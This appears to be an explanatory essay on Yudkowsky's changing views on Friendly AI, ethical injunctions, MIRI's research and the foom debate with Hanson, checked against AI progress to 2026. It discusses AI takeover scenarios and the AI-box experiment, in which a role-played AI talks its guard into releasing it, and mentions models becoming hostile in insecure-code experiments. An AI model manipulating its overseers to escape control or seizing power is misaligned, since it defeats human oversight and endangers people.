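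In 2008, Yudkowsky remembered treating Friendly AI at this stage as a backup for an unlikely case, but *Creating Friendly AI* opens more seriously, saying that the stakes were "simply, the future of humanity". He mentioned a sceptic's example of a machine that exterminates people while turning the solar system into computers to solve a mathematical problem, but hoped that an AI that fully understood human judgement would avoid this. He also wanted a perfect Friendly AI to do the right thing even if all its programmers were mistaken about what that was, so he had kept part of his earlier hope.

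He finally gave up the old view in 2002, while he was trying to write a science fiction story. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, the story involved a mindless device like the Outcome Pump in his essay on wishes. He had already been comparing natural selection with human intelligence. With the device as a third example, he saw that all three steer the future into a narrow range of outcomes, and that a machine could steer it toward anything. He now thought that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

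*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes his realisation that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He meant that good intentions, scientific method and a lead over rivals do not guarantee survival. His new rule was not to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe. This was embarrassing to announce because other AI researchers wanted to see code.

He also regretted changing his mind by small steps. When he admitted a 10% chance of error, and then 20%, he repaired the arguments for the same plan each time, and he later thought he should have stopped and reconsidered everything. This advice seems to conflict with Bayes's theorem, which often requires small changes in belief, but a small change in belief can justify a large change in plan. If the harm from a bad superintelligence is nine times as large as the benefit from a good one, building one stops being worthwhile once the chance of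 a bad one passes 10%.

### What one case can show

The story shows that an intelligent person who cared about reasoning well could plan for six years to build a superintelligence without seeing that it might pointlessly kill everyone. It cannot show how common such mistakes are, since people who never noticed theirs did not write essays about them. It also does not show that his later view is correct. No experiment had refuted the old plan. He changed his mind because he found a new idea convincing, as he had once found the earlier ones.

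Another weakness of the account is that Yudkowsky was unsure of the order of events, or even the years, and people who had been there had already corrected him once. One reader thought that by writing about "Eliezer1997" as if he were somebody else, Yudkowsky risked becoming overconfident about his present views. He answered that people have to be able to declare themselves different from their past selves, but only after doing real work to improve.

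Another commenter asked Yudkowsky how much his past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. Ben Garfinkel took up this question in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), which cited Yudkowsky's early forecasts about nanotechnology and AI as evidence that people should rely less on his estimates of the danger from AI. Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either dropped his overall claim about how much to defer or defended it more explicitly. The early errors are fair evidence that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but they are weaker evidence about his arguments, which readers can examine for themselves.

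### Rules against doing wrong for good reasons

In "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", Yudkowsky argued that people should distrust their own reasons for breaking moral rules, because the human brain is like a computer with corrupted hardware. He imagined a young revolutionary who sincerely believes that the old leaders are corrupt and that he would rule for everyone's benefit. Once he has power, he behaves as they did. He did not have to plan this, because natural selection favoured people who sincerely believed such things and then enjoyed the advantages of power.

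A hypothetical example shows how serious the problem could be. Suppose that 100,000 people are in a position to seize power by force, and that doing so would be for the best in 100 cases. Suppose also that 90% of the people in those 100 cases recognize this, while 5% of the others wrongly reach the same conclusion.

| | Concludes that seizing power is right | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would do good | 90 | 10 | 100 |
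| It would do harm | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 (1.8%) of the 5,085 people who reach the conclusion are right. If all 5,085 act on it, the average good done by the 90 would have to be more than 55 times the average harm done by the rest for the results to balance.

The figures are invented, and the result depends mainly on the 5%. If only one person in 10,000 reached the conclusion wrongly, about 90% of those who reached it would be right. But the people deciding have to estimate their own error rate with the brains they are supposed to distrust. Someone who believes the whole future is at stake can also make the good look thousands of times larger than the harm.

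"Ethical Injunctions" therefore recommends treating some acts as forbidden even when they seem right. Someone who concludes that they should murder an innocent person who has helped them is far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a correct exception. When asked about pushing one person under a trolley to save five, Yudkowsky said that uncorrupted AIs might be right to do it. He refused to extend this answer to humans, because no human could be as certain of the facts as the example requires. The idea was originally about machines, and *Creating Friendly AI* has a section on ethical injunctions as a design feature.

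The philosopher R. M. Hare had proposed a similar division in *Moral Thinking* (1981). His "archangel" has unlimited knowledge and no human weaknesses, so it can choose each act by its consequences. Hare thought ordinary people should usually follow firm, simple principles, and reserve the archangel's method for choosing those principles and settling conflicts between them. He also allowed calm, careful people to use it in unusual cases. Yudkowsky wanted the most serious prohibitions to hold even in those cases, since a person with a clever argument for murder will often feel calm and careful.

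Bernard Williams argued against Hare that people cannot sincerely hold a principle while regarding it as a device for producing good results. Someone who knows why the rule exists will be tempted to break it whenever that reason seems not to apply. Firm rules can also be wrong. People who hid fugitives from the Nazis had to lie, and many of their neighbours probably found good excuses for obeying the law. Yudkowsky's argument works best against acts that give the person doing them money or power. It gives little reason to distrust someone who takes a risk to protect others.

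*The Plan to Singularity*, his early plan, contains an example of the reasoning he later warned against. It recommended opposing any regulation of AI and evading it if necessary, perhaps by moving the project to Australia or China.

The best-known later example is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give most of his fortune to good causes, including AI safety. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and did not accept utilitarian justifications for rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal". If she was right, he had rejected the view that Hare and Yudkowsky defended. But Ellison was testifying for the prosecution after pleading guilty, and his stated philosophy may not be why he committed fraud.

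### Attempting the impossible

Yudkowsky had decided that he did not know how to build a safe superintelligence, but he still intended to find out. "Trying to Try" discusses Yoda's line in *Star Wars*, "Do, or do not. There is no try." A person who plans only to try to solve a problem can carry out that plan by making a respectable effort, even if the problem remains. Yudkowsky wanted people to aim at solving it. They could still admit that they would probably fail, because aiming for a result does not require expecting it.

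"Make an Extraordinary Effort" adds that working very hard in the usual way may not be enough, and that people also have to give up familiar methods and risk looking foolish. "On Doing the Impossible" points out that a problem often looks impossible only because nobody knows where to start, as explaining life once did. People may need to work on such a problem for years before they can judge whether it really is impossible.

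Yudkowsky's main example in "Shut Up and Do the Impossible!" was the AI-box experiment. He played an imprisoned AI in a text conversation lasting at least two hours, while another person played a guard who only had to keep refusing to let it out. He persuaded the first two guards to release him and has never published the conversations. Other people then offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won once more, lost twice and stopped, because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose.

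Three wins out of five show that some people who are sure they would refuse can be persuaded. But they are weak evidence that determination can solve a scientific problem, because a guard is one person who may change their mind, and the players had volunteered. His reason for stopping also suggests that extraordinary effort can put pressure on a person's ethics.

### Modesty and the outside view

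One way to judge whether an impossible problem is worth a lifetime of work is to take the outside view, which psychologists recommend. This means setting aside the details of a plan and asking how similar plans turned out. Students who do this predict more accurately when they will finish their theses. For a small institute trying to solve a problem that an entire field has barely begun, the outside view gives a low chance of success.

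Yudkowsky discussed this method in "The Weak Inside View", a chapter of his debate with Hanson. He accepted the outside view for theses, which resemble one another closely. A machine that can improve itself has no obvious group of similar cases, and people can pick whichever group gives the answer they like. He thought reasoning about causes could still support rough predictions, though seldom exact dates.

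Epistemic modesty is the stronger view that people should move toward the views of others who are equally well informed. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same priors must assign the same probability to an event if each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Yudkowsky replied in "The Modesty Argument" that a dreamer may wrongly feel awake, but this gives someone who is awake no reason to doubt that they are. The reply works only if being right feels different from being wrong, and his own history shows that it may not.

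He also thought that people misuse humility, as when a lazy student says that nobody can be sure of anything and stops checking. LessWrong Wiki's *Article summaries* summarizes "The Proper Use of Humility" as advice to use humility to justify further action. An engineer does this by adding a safety margin in case of error.

Hallquist criticized the author's confidence but, according to *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, accepted that a dedicated amateur can sometimes reasonably hold strong opinions on a question that divides the experts.

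In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky offered a test case for whether he could beat the experts. He had agreed with economics bloggers that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and he wrote that when the bank changed course in 2013, a shrinking economy began to grow by 2.3%. The bloggers had a good argument, which many academic economists shared. But Japan's economy had already grown in 2010 and 2012, and growth almost stopped in 2014, when the government raised its sales tax. The example is therefore poor evidence that he could beat the experts, and it shows how easily someone can accept a result that confirms their judgement.

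### How MIRI judged its research

In the comments under the 2008 essay, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, warned that people who tried to make AI safe without a concrete design would probably miss important things and take longer than whoever built the first powerful AI. Yudkowsky replied that safety was part of the design and could not be added as a separate module. He called the problem a "sheer blank wall" and said that nobody could see what it required while watching their rivals. A commenter compared this approach to thinking about the Great American Novel all one's life before writing a word. Another answered that it "sounds a lot better" if a bad novel could destroy the world.

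MIRI mostly followed Yudkowsky's approach and worked on mathematical questions about idealised agents. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), MIRI's side argued that technical work attracted stronger thinkers than strategy work did, and taught them things about AI that they would not learn "from a philosopher's chair". The work produced some respected mathematics, including logical induction in 2016.

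In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research, and kept most of it secret in case it helped others build dangerous AI. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, reported that this research had largely failed, and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main effort. Yudkowsky wrote in April 2022 that MIRI had not solved the problem but at least knew it hadn't. He advised readers to keep improving humanity's small chance of survival without pretending that a doomed plan would work. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It said technical work was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and called on governments to halt the development of more advanced AI.

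Legg was right that others would build powerful AI first. MIRI's failure counts against the hope that a small group could succeed through talent and exceptional effort. It does not show that the problem was insoluble, because the institute had few researchers and set itself a very high standard. MIRI deserves some credit for admitting failure publicly, as the autobiographical essays recommend, when it depended on donations.

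### Whether the rules conflict

The two sets of rules can be consistent because they apply to different decisions. It makes sense to require much stronger evidence for seizing power than for working on a problem that may be hopeless, since someone who wrongly seizes power may ruin a country, while a mathematician who spends ten years on a hopeless problem has wasted ten years. Yudkowsky also separated effort from belief, so a person can work as hard as possible on a problem while expecting to fail.

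The reasons for the rules are harder to reconcile with each other. The case for ethical injunctions takes an outside view: most people who think they have found a good reason to seize power are wrong, so anyone who thinks so should assume they are wrong too. Yet Yudkowsky told readers who think they can solve a problem that has defeated everyone else to look at the problem itself and ignore the odds, even though most people who think this are also wrong. He could answer that evolution gave people a special bias about power, but believing that one's own small group must save the world is flattering too, and it brings status and money.

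The conflict becomes serious when the impossible project is itself a bid for power. The Singularity Institute hoped to build a superintelligence that would shape the whole future, and Yudkowsky believed its builders would be acting for everyone, just as the young revolutionary believes he is. Coherent extrapolated volition was partly an answer to this, since the machine would follow humanity's wishes instead of its programmers'. But the programmers would still have to decide, without asking everyone else, that their design was good enough to switch on.

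## Predictions about how AI would be built, checked against deep learning

MIRI's early plans relied on Yudkowsky's forecast of how people would build AI. He expected artificial general intelligence to come from a deep theory of intelligence, probably with new mathematics, and he thought a small group might find it. Instead, companies built today's leading systems without such a theory, using deep learning to train very large neural networks on human writing.

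### What Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks

A neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes them on. In "Logical or Connectionist AI?", posted on 17 November 2008, Yudkowsky described how the idea developed. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957 had a single layer of weights, and answered yes if the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant was above zero. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out that it could never learn to say yes when exactly one of two inputs was on. With weights v and w and a constant b, that would require

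v + b > 0, w + b > 0, b ≤ 0 and v + w + b ≤ 0.

Adding the first two conditions gives v + w + 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives v + w + 2b ≤ 0, so no choice of weights works.

A network with more layers can solve this problem, but for years nobody knew how to adjust all its weights. Backpropagation, which Yudkowsky dated to 1974, does this with calculus. It starts from the error in the network's answer and works backwards, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

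In hindsight, this seemed so obvious to Yudkowsky that he would have guessed researchers thought of it in a couple of hours, but it took them 17 years. He concluded that people should not put off work on Friendly AI just because AI seemed 30 years away.

He was much ruder about how people promoted neural networks. Neural networks had also failed to produce real AI for 30 years, he wrote, so "don't tell me it's still the new revolutionary idea in AI". He thought outsiders kept suggesting them because of "a successful marketing campaign thirty goddamned years ago". In the comments he added, "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts."

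The next day, in *Failure by Analogy*, he attacked the argument that neural networks should become intelligent because they are like the brain. He wrote that they resemble biology "around as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim". The Wright brothers had looked at birds, but they could explain how their wings produced lift without mentioning birds. He also mocked people who estimated the brain's computing power at 10^17 operations per second and expected intelligence to emerge from any computer that fast. *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* similarly challenges builders of neural networks to explain, without referring to the brain, where the intelligence will come from.

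*Selling Nonapples*, posted a few days earlier, instead criticizes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who built robots out of many simple reflexes, with no central plan or model of the world. Yudkowsky compared this to a wagon-maker giving up on wood and deciding to use "nonwood", without saying what that is. He preferred the work of Sebastian Thrun, whose team won a 2005 desert race for driverless cars. Thrun had written a programming language that combined probabilities with gradient descent, the method of small downhill steps that backpropagation makes possible. He used it to program a mail-delivery robot in 137 lines and train it in under two hours. So Yudkowsky praised one of the main techniques of deep learning in the same week that he mocked neural networks.

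### Did he reject neural networks or a bad argument for them?

Yudkowsky's defenders say he rejected only the bad argument. After mentioning the 30 years of failure, he wrote, "I don't think this particular raw fact licenses any conclusions in particular." He also admired a robot that learned to run using a network of about twenty neurons, though its builders had given each neuron its own equation and knew exactly how the network worked.

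Yudkowsky's critics reply that someone who saw deep learning coming would hardly have written these passages. The best evidence for their view is "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", from December 2008. According to a summary quoted by MinibearRex, people need to truly understand what they are trying to make in order to make progress. Yudkowsky accepted in the essay that an exact copy of the brain, or a repeat of evolution inside a computer, would work without such understanding, but he was far more doubtful about running advanced neural networks on powerful computers.

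A reader of the later rerun objected that machine learning routinely produced algorithms that worked although nobody understood them. Earlier inventors had also built things that worked without understanding why. The Montgolfier brothers launched a balloon in 1783 believing that smoke, rather than hot air, made it rise.

The critics are right that Yudkowsky's forecast was wrong. He doubted that people could get powerful AI by enlarging neural networks without a theory of intelligence, but they have. Most experts made the same mistake. In 2008, reading handwritten digits was one of the best things a neural network could do, and Shane Legg was unusual in expecting human-level AI by the mid-2020s.

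The defenders are right that resemblance to the brain proved nothing. Yudkowsky's worry about safety has also held up much better than his forecast. In the AI chapter he drafted in 2006, he complained that nobody could see how a neural network made its decisions. His "nightmare scenario" was a world with "mature, powerful, publicly available AI techniques" that could produce unfriendly AI but not Friendly AI.

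After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that he had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. In 2023 he told the interviewer Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had expected the technology to get. In a TED talk that year, he described AI systems as "giant, inscrutable matrices of floating point numbers". He guessed that AI would surpass humanity after at most two more breakthroughs as large as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind most language models.

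### The debate with Hanson

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued for several weeks on Overcoming Bias about how quickly an AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky thought one project might leave the rest of the world behind almost at once, which he called going "foom". Hanson and Yudkowsky later published the exchange as a book.

Yudkowsky argued that whatever produced past improvements had itself hardly improved. Evolution produced increasingly complicated animals, but the animals did not make evolution work better, apart from rare inventions such as sex. People have likewise improved their tools and sciences with much the same brains as the first farmers had. He thought an AI that could redesign itself would use each improvement to look for the next.

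He compared this to pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed c, the distance x grows in a straight line. If the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, it grows exponentially:

dx/dt = c gives x = x₀ + ct, but dx/dt = rx gives x = x₀e^(rt).

Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to fizzle out or to explode. To see why, suppose that each gain in ability leads to another gain k times as large. Starting from a gain of 1, the total is

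1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k), if k is less than 1.

The total is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. Once k reaches 1, the total has no limit. His example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite. Little happened until the pile was big enough for each neutron to produce an average of 1.0006 new ones. The reaction then doubled in strength every two minutes.

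Yudkowsky also compared self-improving AI to the first molecule that could copy itself, since all life on Earth descends from that molecule and none from the others around it. He answered people who expected each step in intelligence to be much harder than the last by arguing that human ancestors had evolved under fairly constant selection pressure and the later steps had not taken exponentially longer.

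Hanson thought about AI as an economist thinks about tools. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to make better tools until it can take over the world. The closest real example he knew was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed using computers this way in 1962. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating any industry.

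Hanson concluded that good tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Competitors also copy one another, share standards and buy each other's products. Modern humans had displaced their rivals, but farming and industry had spread more widely, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily. He expected the next great change to speed up growth enormously too, with the economy perhaps doubling every month, but with many people and firms taking part.

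Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not fed back strongly enough into the minds that designed them. Hanson objected that this theory was new and untested, while economists had spent decades testing theirs. He also thought it did not fit history well. Yudkowsky treated writing as one of the great accelerators, but few early farmers could write, and Hanson thought farming was more likely to have led to writing than the reverse.

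Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much an AI would need to be told. In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that could revise its own rules but eventually stopped making progress. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked insight. Lenat decided it knew too little, and started Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge by hand until a machine could learn by reading. Hanson found this plausible, but Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wasting his life.

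Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly over speed. Hanson summarized Yudkowsky as expecting an AI to go from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week. He agreed that if this could happen and nobody could stop other projects, the only sensible strategy would be to build a friendly AI first. But he found it hardest to believe that growth could be so much faster than any seen before.

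### How the forecasts have turned out

Building the leading systems has required far more money than a small charity could raise. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Ideas have also mattered a great deal. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in ability, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Yet in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Finding better algorithms takes many experiments, which need many chips.

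No company has a large lead over the others. In October 2026, the top six scores on a set of practical tasks in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* went to models from six different companies. Google's model scored 69%, Anthropic's 67% and OpenAI's 63%, and the sixth scored 55%. These were public models, and a company could have a much better one that it hasn't released.

Rival AI companies have begun to share some of their data. In November, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this had a real downside for the company. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures.

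Yudkowsky and Hanson were both partly right about AI's need for knowledge. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go player in the world without studying any human games. Yudkowsky thought this supported him, and wrote that "reality held a more extreme position than I did". Hanson replied that Go is a narrow problem that requires little knowledge of the world. Language models need a vast amount of knowledge, as Hanson expected, but they get it from ordinary text using a fairly simple design, and nobody had to enter it by hand.

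These models also became fluent long before they could do everything people can, and hundreds of millions of people talked to chatbots that still made elementary mistakes. In Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's view, by contrast, the AI stays fairly invisible until it is clever enough to take over.

AI now contributes to AI research, as Yudkowsky predicted. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. On eight open-ended research tasks, a model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding program carried them out. The comparison was the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, and cost about 30 times as much. The computing-power ratio is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

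The models' efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, but their final scores were still doubling about every 15 months.

The effect on actual research seems smaller so far. The 2026 post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year and about 1.6 times as fast later. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) investigated whether the model would "dramatically" accelerate Anthropic's research.

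Progress has sped up, but by much less than Yudkowsky's scenario requires. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its general index of ability rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. People developed the new training method behind these models, so the acceleration is not evidence that AI had begun to redesign itself.

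Yudkowsky has beaten a more cautious forecaster at least once. In 2021 he gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected smoother progress, gave it 8%. AI reached that standard in time, but this is only weak evidence in Yudkowsky's favour because his probability was only about twice Christiano's.

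| Claim | Who made it | What has happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI requires a deep theory of intelligence | Yudkowsky | Companies trained it without one | Wrong |
| A small team could build AGI first | Yudkowsky | The leaders are large companies spending billions | Wrong so far |
| AI methods could become powerful while staying opaque and hard to make safe | Yudkowsky | Nobody can fully explain how the leading models work | Right |
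| An AI would attract little notice until it was ready to take over | Yudkowsky, as summarized by Hanson | Fluent chatbots became widely used first | Wrong so far |
| AI will speed up AI research | Yudkowsky | It does, by a modest amount on current estimates | Right, but the eventual size is open |
| AI will go from below human level to far above it within about a week | Yudkowsky, as summarized by Hanson | Abilities have grown over years | Open |
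| Many firms will share in the progress | Hanson | Several companies have similar public models | Right so far |
| Hand-entered knowledge is a plausible route to AI that learns by reading | Lenat, supported by Hanson | Language models learned from ordinary text | Wrong |
| Computer copies of human brains will probably come before other human-level AI | Hanson | Nobody has copied a human brain | Looks wrong |

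Hanson has the better record on how the industry would develop, but he badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2012 he asked experts how far their fields had come in twenty years, and estimated from their answers that human-level AI was two to four centuries away.

The forecast of a sudden takeoff remains open, because people still direct most of the research. One uncertainty is whether AI could keep improving its own software without more computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers the obstacle that some improvements help little in small experiments but a great deal in large ones, so part of the apparent progress in software may depend on having bigger computers. He thinks this would slow a software intelligence explosion only slightly, but that nobody can tell whether one will happen until AI companies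 publish more data.

### Cannell's criticism

The programmer Jacob Cannell traces Yudkowsky's mistakes to a wrong picture of the brain. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky described intelligence as a "complex supersystem" of many specialized, interdependent processes. Someone who believes this will expect to have to understand and build each part. In a 2015 essay, Cannell argued that most of the brain is a general learning system, and that people acquire most of their mental skills from experience. If so, a large network with a good learning rule and enough data could acquire them too.

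There is good evidence that the brain is flexible. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, the animals could use that part to respond to light. The success of language models also supports Cannell's view. But a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while large models train on more than ten trillion. Evolution may have given children useful specialized machinery, or at least a much better way to learn.

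Cannell also defended estimates based on the brain's computing power. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used one to predict human-level machines in about forty years. The figure that Yudkowsky mocked in 2008, 10^17 operations per second, now looks quite reasonable too. At that speed, a computer would take about 32 years to perform 10^26 operations, the limit that Kaplan gave for most of the 2026 Claude models. A person takes about that long to grow up and become an expert. The match may be partly luck, because estimates of the brain's power differ by factors of thousands.

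A third disagreement is about how much more energy-efficient than the brain an AI could be. Yudkowsky estimated in 2021 that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the physical minimum for its computations. Cannell replied that reliable calculations and long-distance signals need much more energy than that minimum, so the brain is already close to the practical limit and an AI could not become vastly more efficient overnight. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, disputed Cannell's figures for sending signals along wires. Even if Cannell is right, an AI could use far more power than the brain, which runs on about 20 watts. A large data centre can use several million times as much.

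### Predicting where AI ends up

Yudkowsky's general defence of his record is that it can be easier to predict where something will end up than how it will get there. In their 2025 book, he and Soares give the example of an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Nobody can predict where each molecule will go, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. By the same reasoning, he could be wrong about neural networks and still be right that a superintelligence would destroy humanity.

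This is a fair point about forecasting, but the ice example relies on a thoroughly tested theory. *Failure by Analogy* suggests asking how shocked a person could reasonably be if a prediction failed. Astronomers would have good reason to be astonished if they found Mercury in the orbit of Mars, but someone who had seen house prices rise for twenty years would have no such reason when they fell. Yudkowsky's argument about superintelligence is more than an extrapolation from past trends, but it has no record of successful predictions comparable to that of planetary astronomy. His failed forecasts are a reason to be less sure of his judgement about AI, including where it will end up.

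### Which parts of the case for concern depend on these forecasts

The claim that an intelligent machine can have bad goals does not depend on how people build the machine. Deep learning makes a machine's goals harder to check, because developers cannot read them in a network's weights. Yudkowsky had hoped for a design whose goals people could check mathematically.

The claim that one flawed AI would decide the whole future depends much more on who was right in the debate with Hanson. If several companies' systems remain about equally capable, they might restrain one another, or people might use some of them to detect misbehaviour by others. This would help little if all the systems had similar flaws, which is possible when companies use similar methods and data.

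Slower progress also weakens the claim that developers will get only one chance, because they have already found and corrected many faults in weaker models. Yudkowsky answers that the most dangerous faults will appear only in a system too powerful to correct, and gradual progress does not rule that out.

Cannell's criticism also applies to the assumption that an AI's mind would probably be utterly unlike a human one. Models trained on human writing share many human concepts and some human biases, so they are not random picks from the range of possible minds Yudkowsky described. But they can still become hostile, as in the experiments with insecure code, and future systems may learn less from human writing and more from trial and error.

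## Where the ideas came from and which ones later researchers took up

Yudkowsky was mostly wrong about how people would build AI, but researchers still use several of his ideas about the goals an AI might have. Many of those ideas were older than the essays. Readers have to compare texts to find out who influenced whom, and this gives only limited evidence. A citation shows that a writer knew of an earlier work, but not always that they had read it. Two similar passages without a citation could mean that one writer borrowed from the other, that both drew on a third writer, or that each had the idea independently.

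### Earlier versions of the ideas

*Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists dozens of academic works that overlap with the essays. Muehlhauser was Yudkowsky's colleague and ran the Singularity Institute at the time. Eric Raymond, a programmer about twenty years older than Yudkowsky, had grown up on many of the same books. For *Rationalism before the Sequences* (2021), he emailed Yudkowsky to ask which ones he had read.

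| Idea | Earlier work | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as the logic of belief | E. T. Jaynes | Cited |
| Systematic errors of judgement | Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman | Cited |
| Categories with typical and less typical members | Eleanor Rosch | Cited |
| Categories without strict definitions | Ludwig Wittgenstein, W. V. Quine | Quine at second hand, Wittgenstein probably so |
| "The map is not the territory" | Alfred Korzybski | Mainly through S. I. Hayakawa, whom Yudkowsky cited |
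| Believing that one ought to believe something | Daniel Dennett | Cited |
| Explaining why a question seems puzzling | Gary Drescher | Same method, but unclear whether Yudkowsky had read him |
| "Right" as a name for a complicated standard | Frank Jackson | Apparently uncited |
| Intelligence explosion | I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge | Cited |
| Decisions as the output of a procedure | Wolfgang Spohn | Apparently reached independently |

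Yudkowsky sometimes credited people he had not read. He described *Making Beliefs Pay Rent* as following the American philosopher C. S. Peirce. But he told Raymond that he had read neither the 1878 paper where Peirce set out the idea nor Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", and knew both from later writers.

Korzybski founded a movement called General Semantics in the 1930s to stop people confusing words with things. Raymond calls him "an absolutely terrible writer", but Yudkowsky had read Hayakawa's much clearer *Language in Thought and Action* and A. E. van Vogt's novel *The World of Null-A*, whose hero has trained in Korzybski's methods. Raymond thinks such science fiction made lonely, clever teenagers want to become more rational long before they had a community to join. Yudkowsky has pointed out that the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby also grew up reading van Vogt, so some of the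 similarities in their writing may come from the novels.

Raymond also discusses analytic philosophy and Zen Buddhism, whose riddling style Yudkowsky imitates. Raymond explains the tone and ambition of the essays well but says almost nothing about AI.

The sources for the AI argument are easier to find. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965 and called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge warned in 1993 that humanity might not survive. Muehlhauser also names a 1947 story by Jack Williamson, in which robots built to protect people forbid them to do anything risky. He lists several works from 1966 on that anticipate some of Yudkowsky's points, though Yudkowsky had probably not read them.

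It is harder to tell whether Yudkowsky drew on the afterword that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in 1984 for Vinge's *True Names*, the book that started Yudkowsky's career. Minsky warned that it is dangerous to give a powerful machine a wish without understanding how the machine will carry it out, and Yudkowsky's essay on wishes makes much the same point. Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky had probably read the afterword, but the resemblance alone doesn't prove that he did, and the library copy may not have included it.

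The best example of independent discovery comes from decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has placed $1,000 in an open box. It has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave the open one behind. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the average winnings are:

- closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

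Many philosophers still recommend taking both, because the money is already in place and two boxes always contain $1,000 more than one. From 2003 onwards, the German philosopher Spohn published a different analysis, in which he added the player's intention to a diagram of causes. A few years later, Yudkowsky added the output of the player's decision procedure to a similar diagram. The predictor's guess and the player's choice both depend on this output, so a player should consider its effect on both.

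Muehlhauser thought the two theories had the same core. A commenter answered that Spohn lacked the idea that a decision is the result of an algorithm that could run in two places. This idea explains why two copies of a program should cooperate even when each could gain by betraying the other, a conclusion Spohn had struggled to justify.

### The argument about credit

Muehlhauser said he made his list because he thought readers mistook ordinary academic views for the odd beliefs of one website, credited Yudkowsky with other people's ideas, and could not find the relevant literature. One reader soon wrote on Twitter that the Sequences were "mostly not original".

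Yudkowsky was annoyed, and replied in the comments that he had cited his sources on evolution and bias, and that nobody he had met thought the essays more original than they were. On the philosophical parts, he argued that philosophers have said so many different things that a critic can find an earlier match for almost any conclusion. He compared this to crediting Leibniz with modern physics. He thought most of the substance was in the reasons for a conclusion, its exact form and what the author does with it.

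Muehlhauser answered that he had only claimed overlap, and that he often met readers who thought the essays more original than they were. He had cited some books published after the essays to recommend up-to-date summaries of older work. He added a line saying that most of the content was probably original, though he admitted he had not looked very hard for the original parts.

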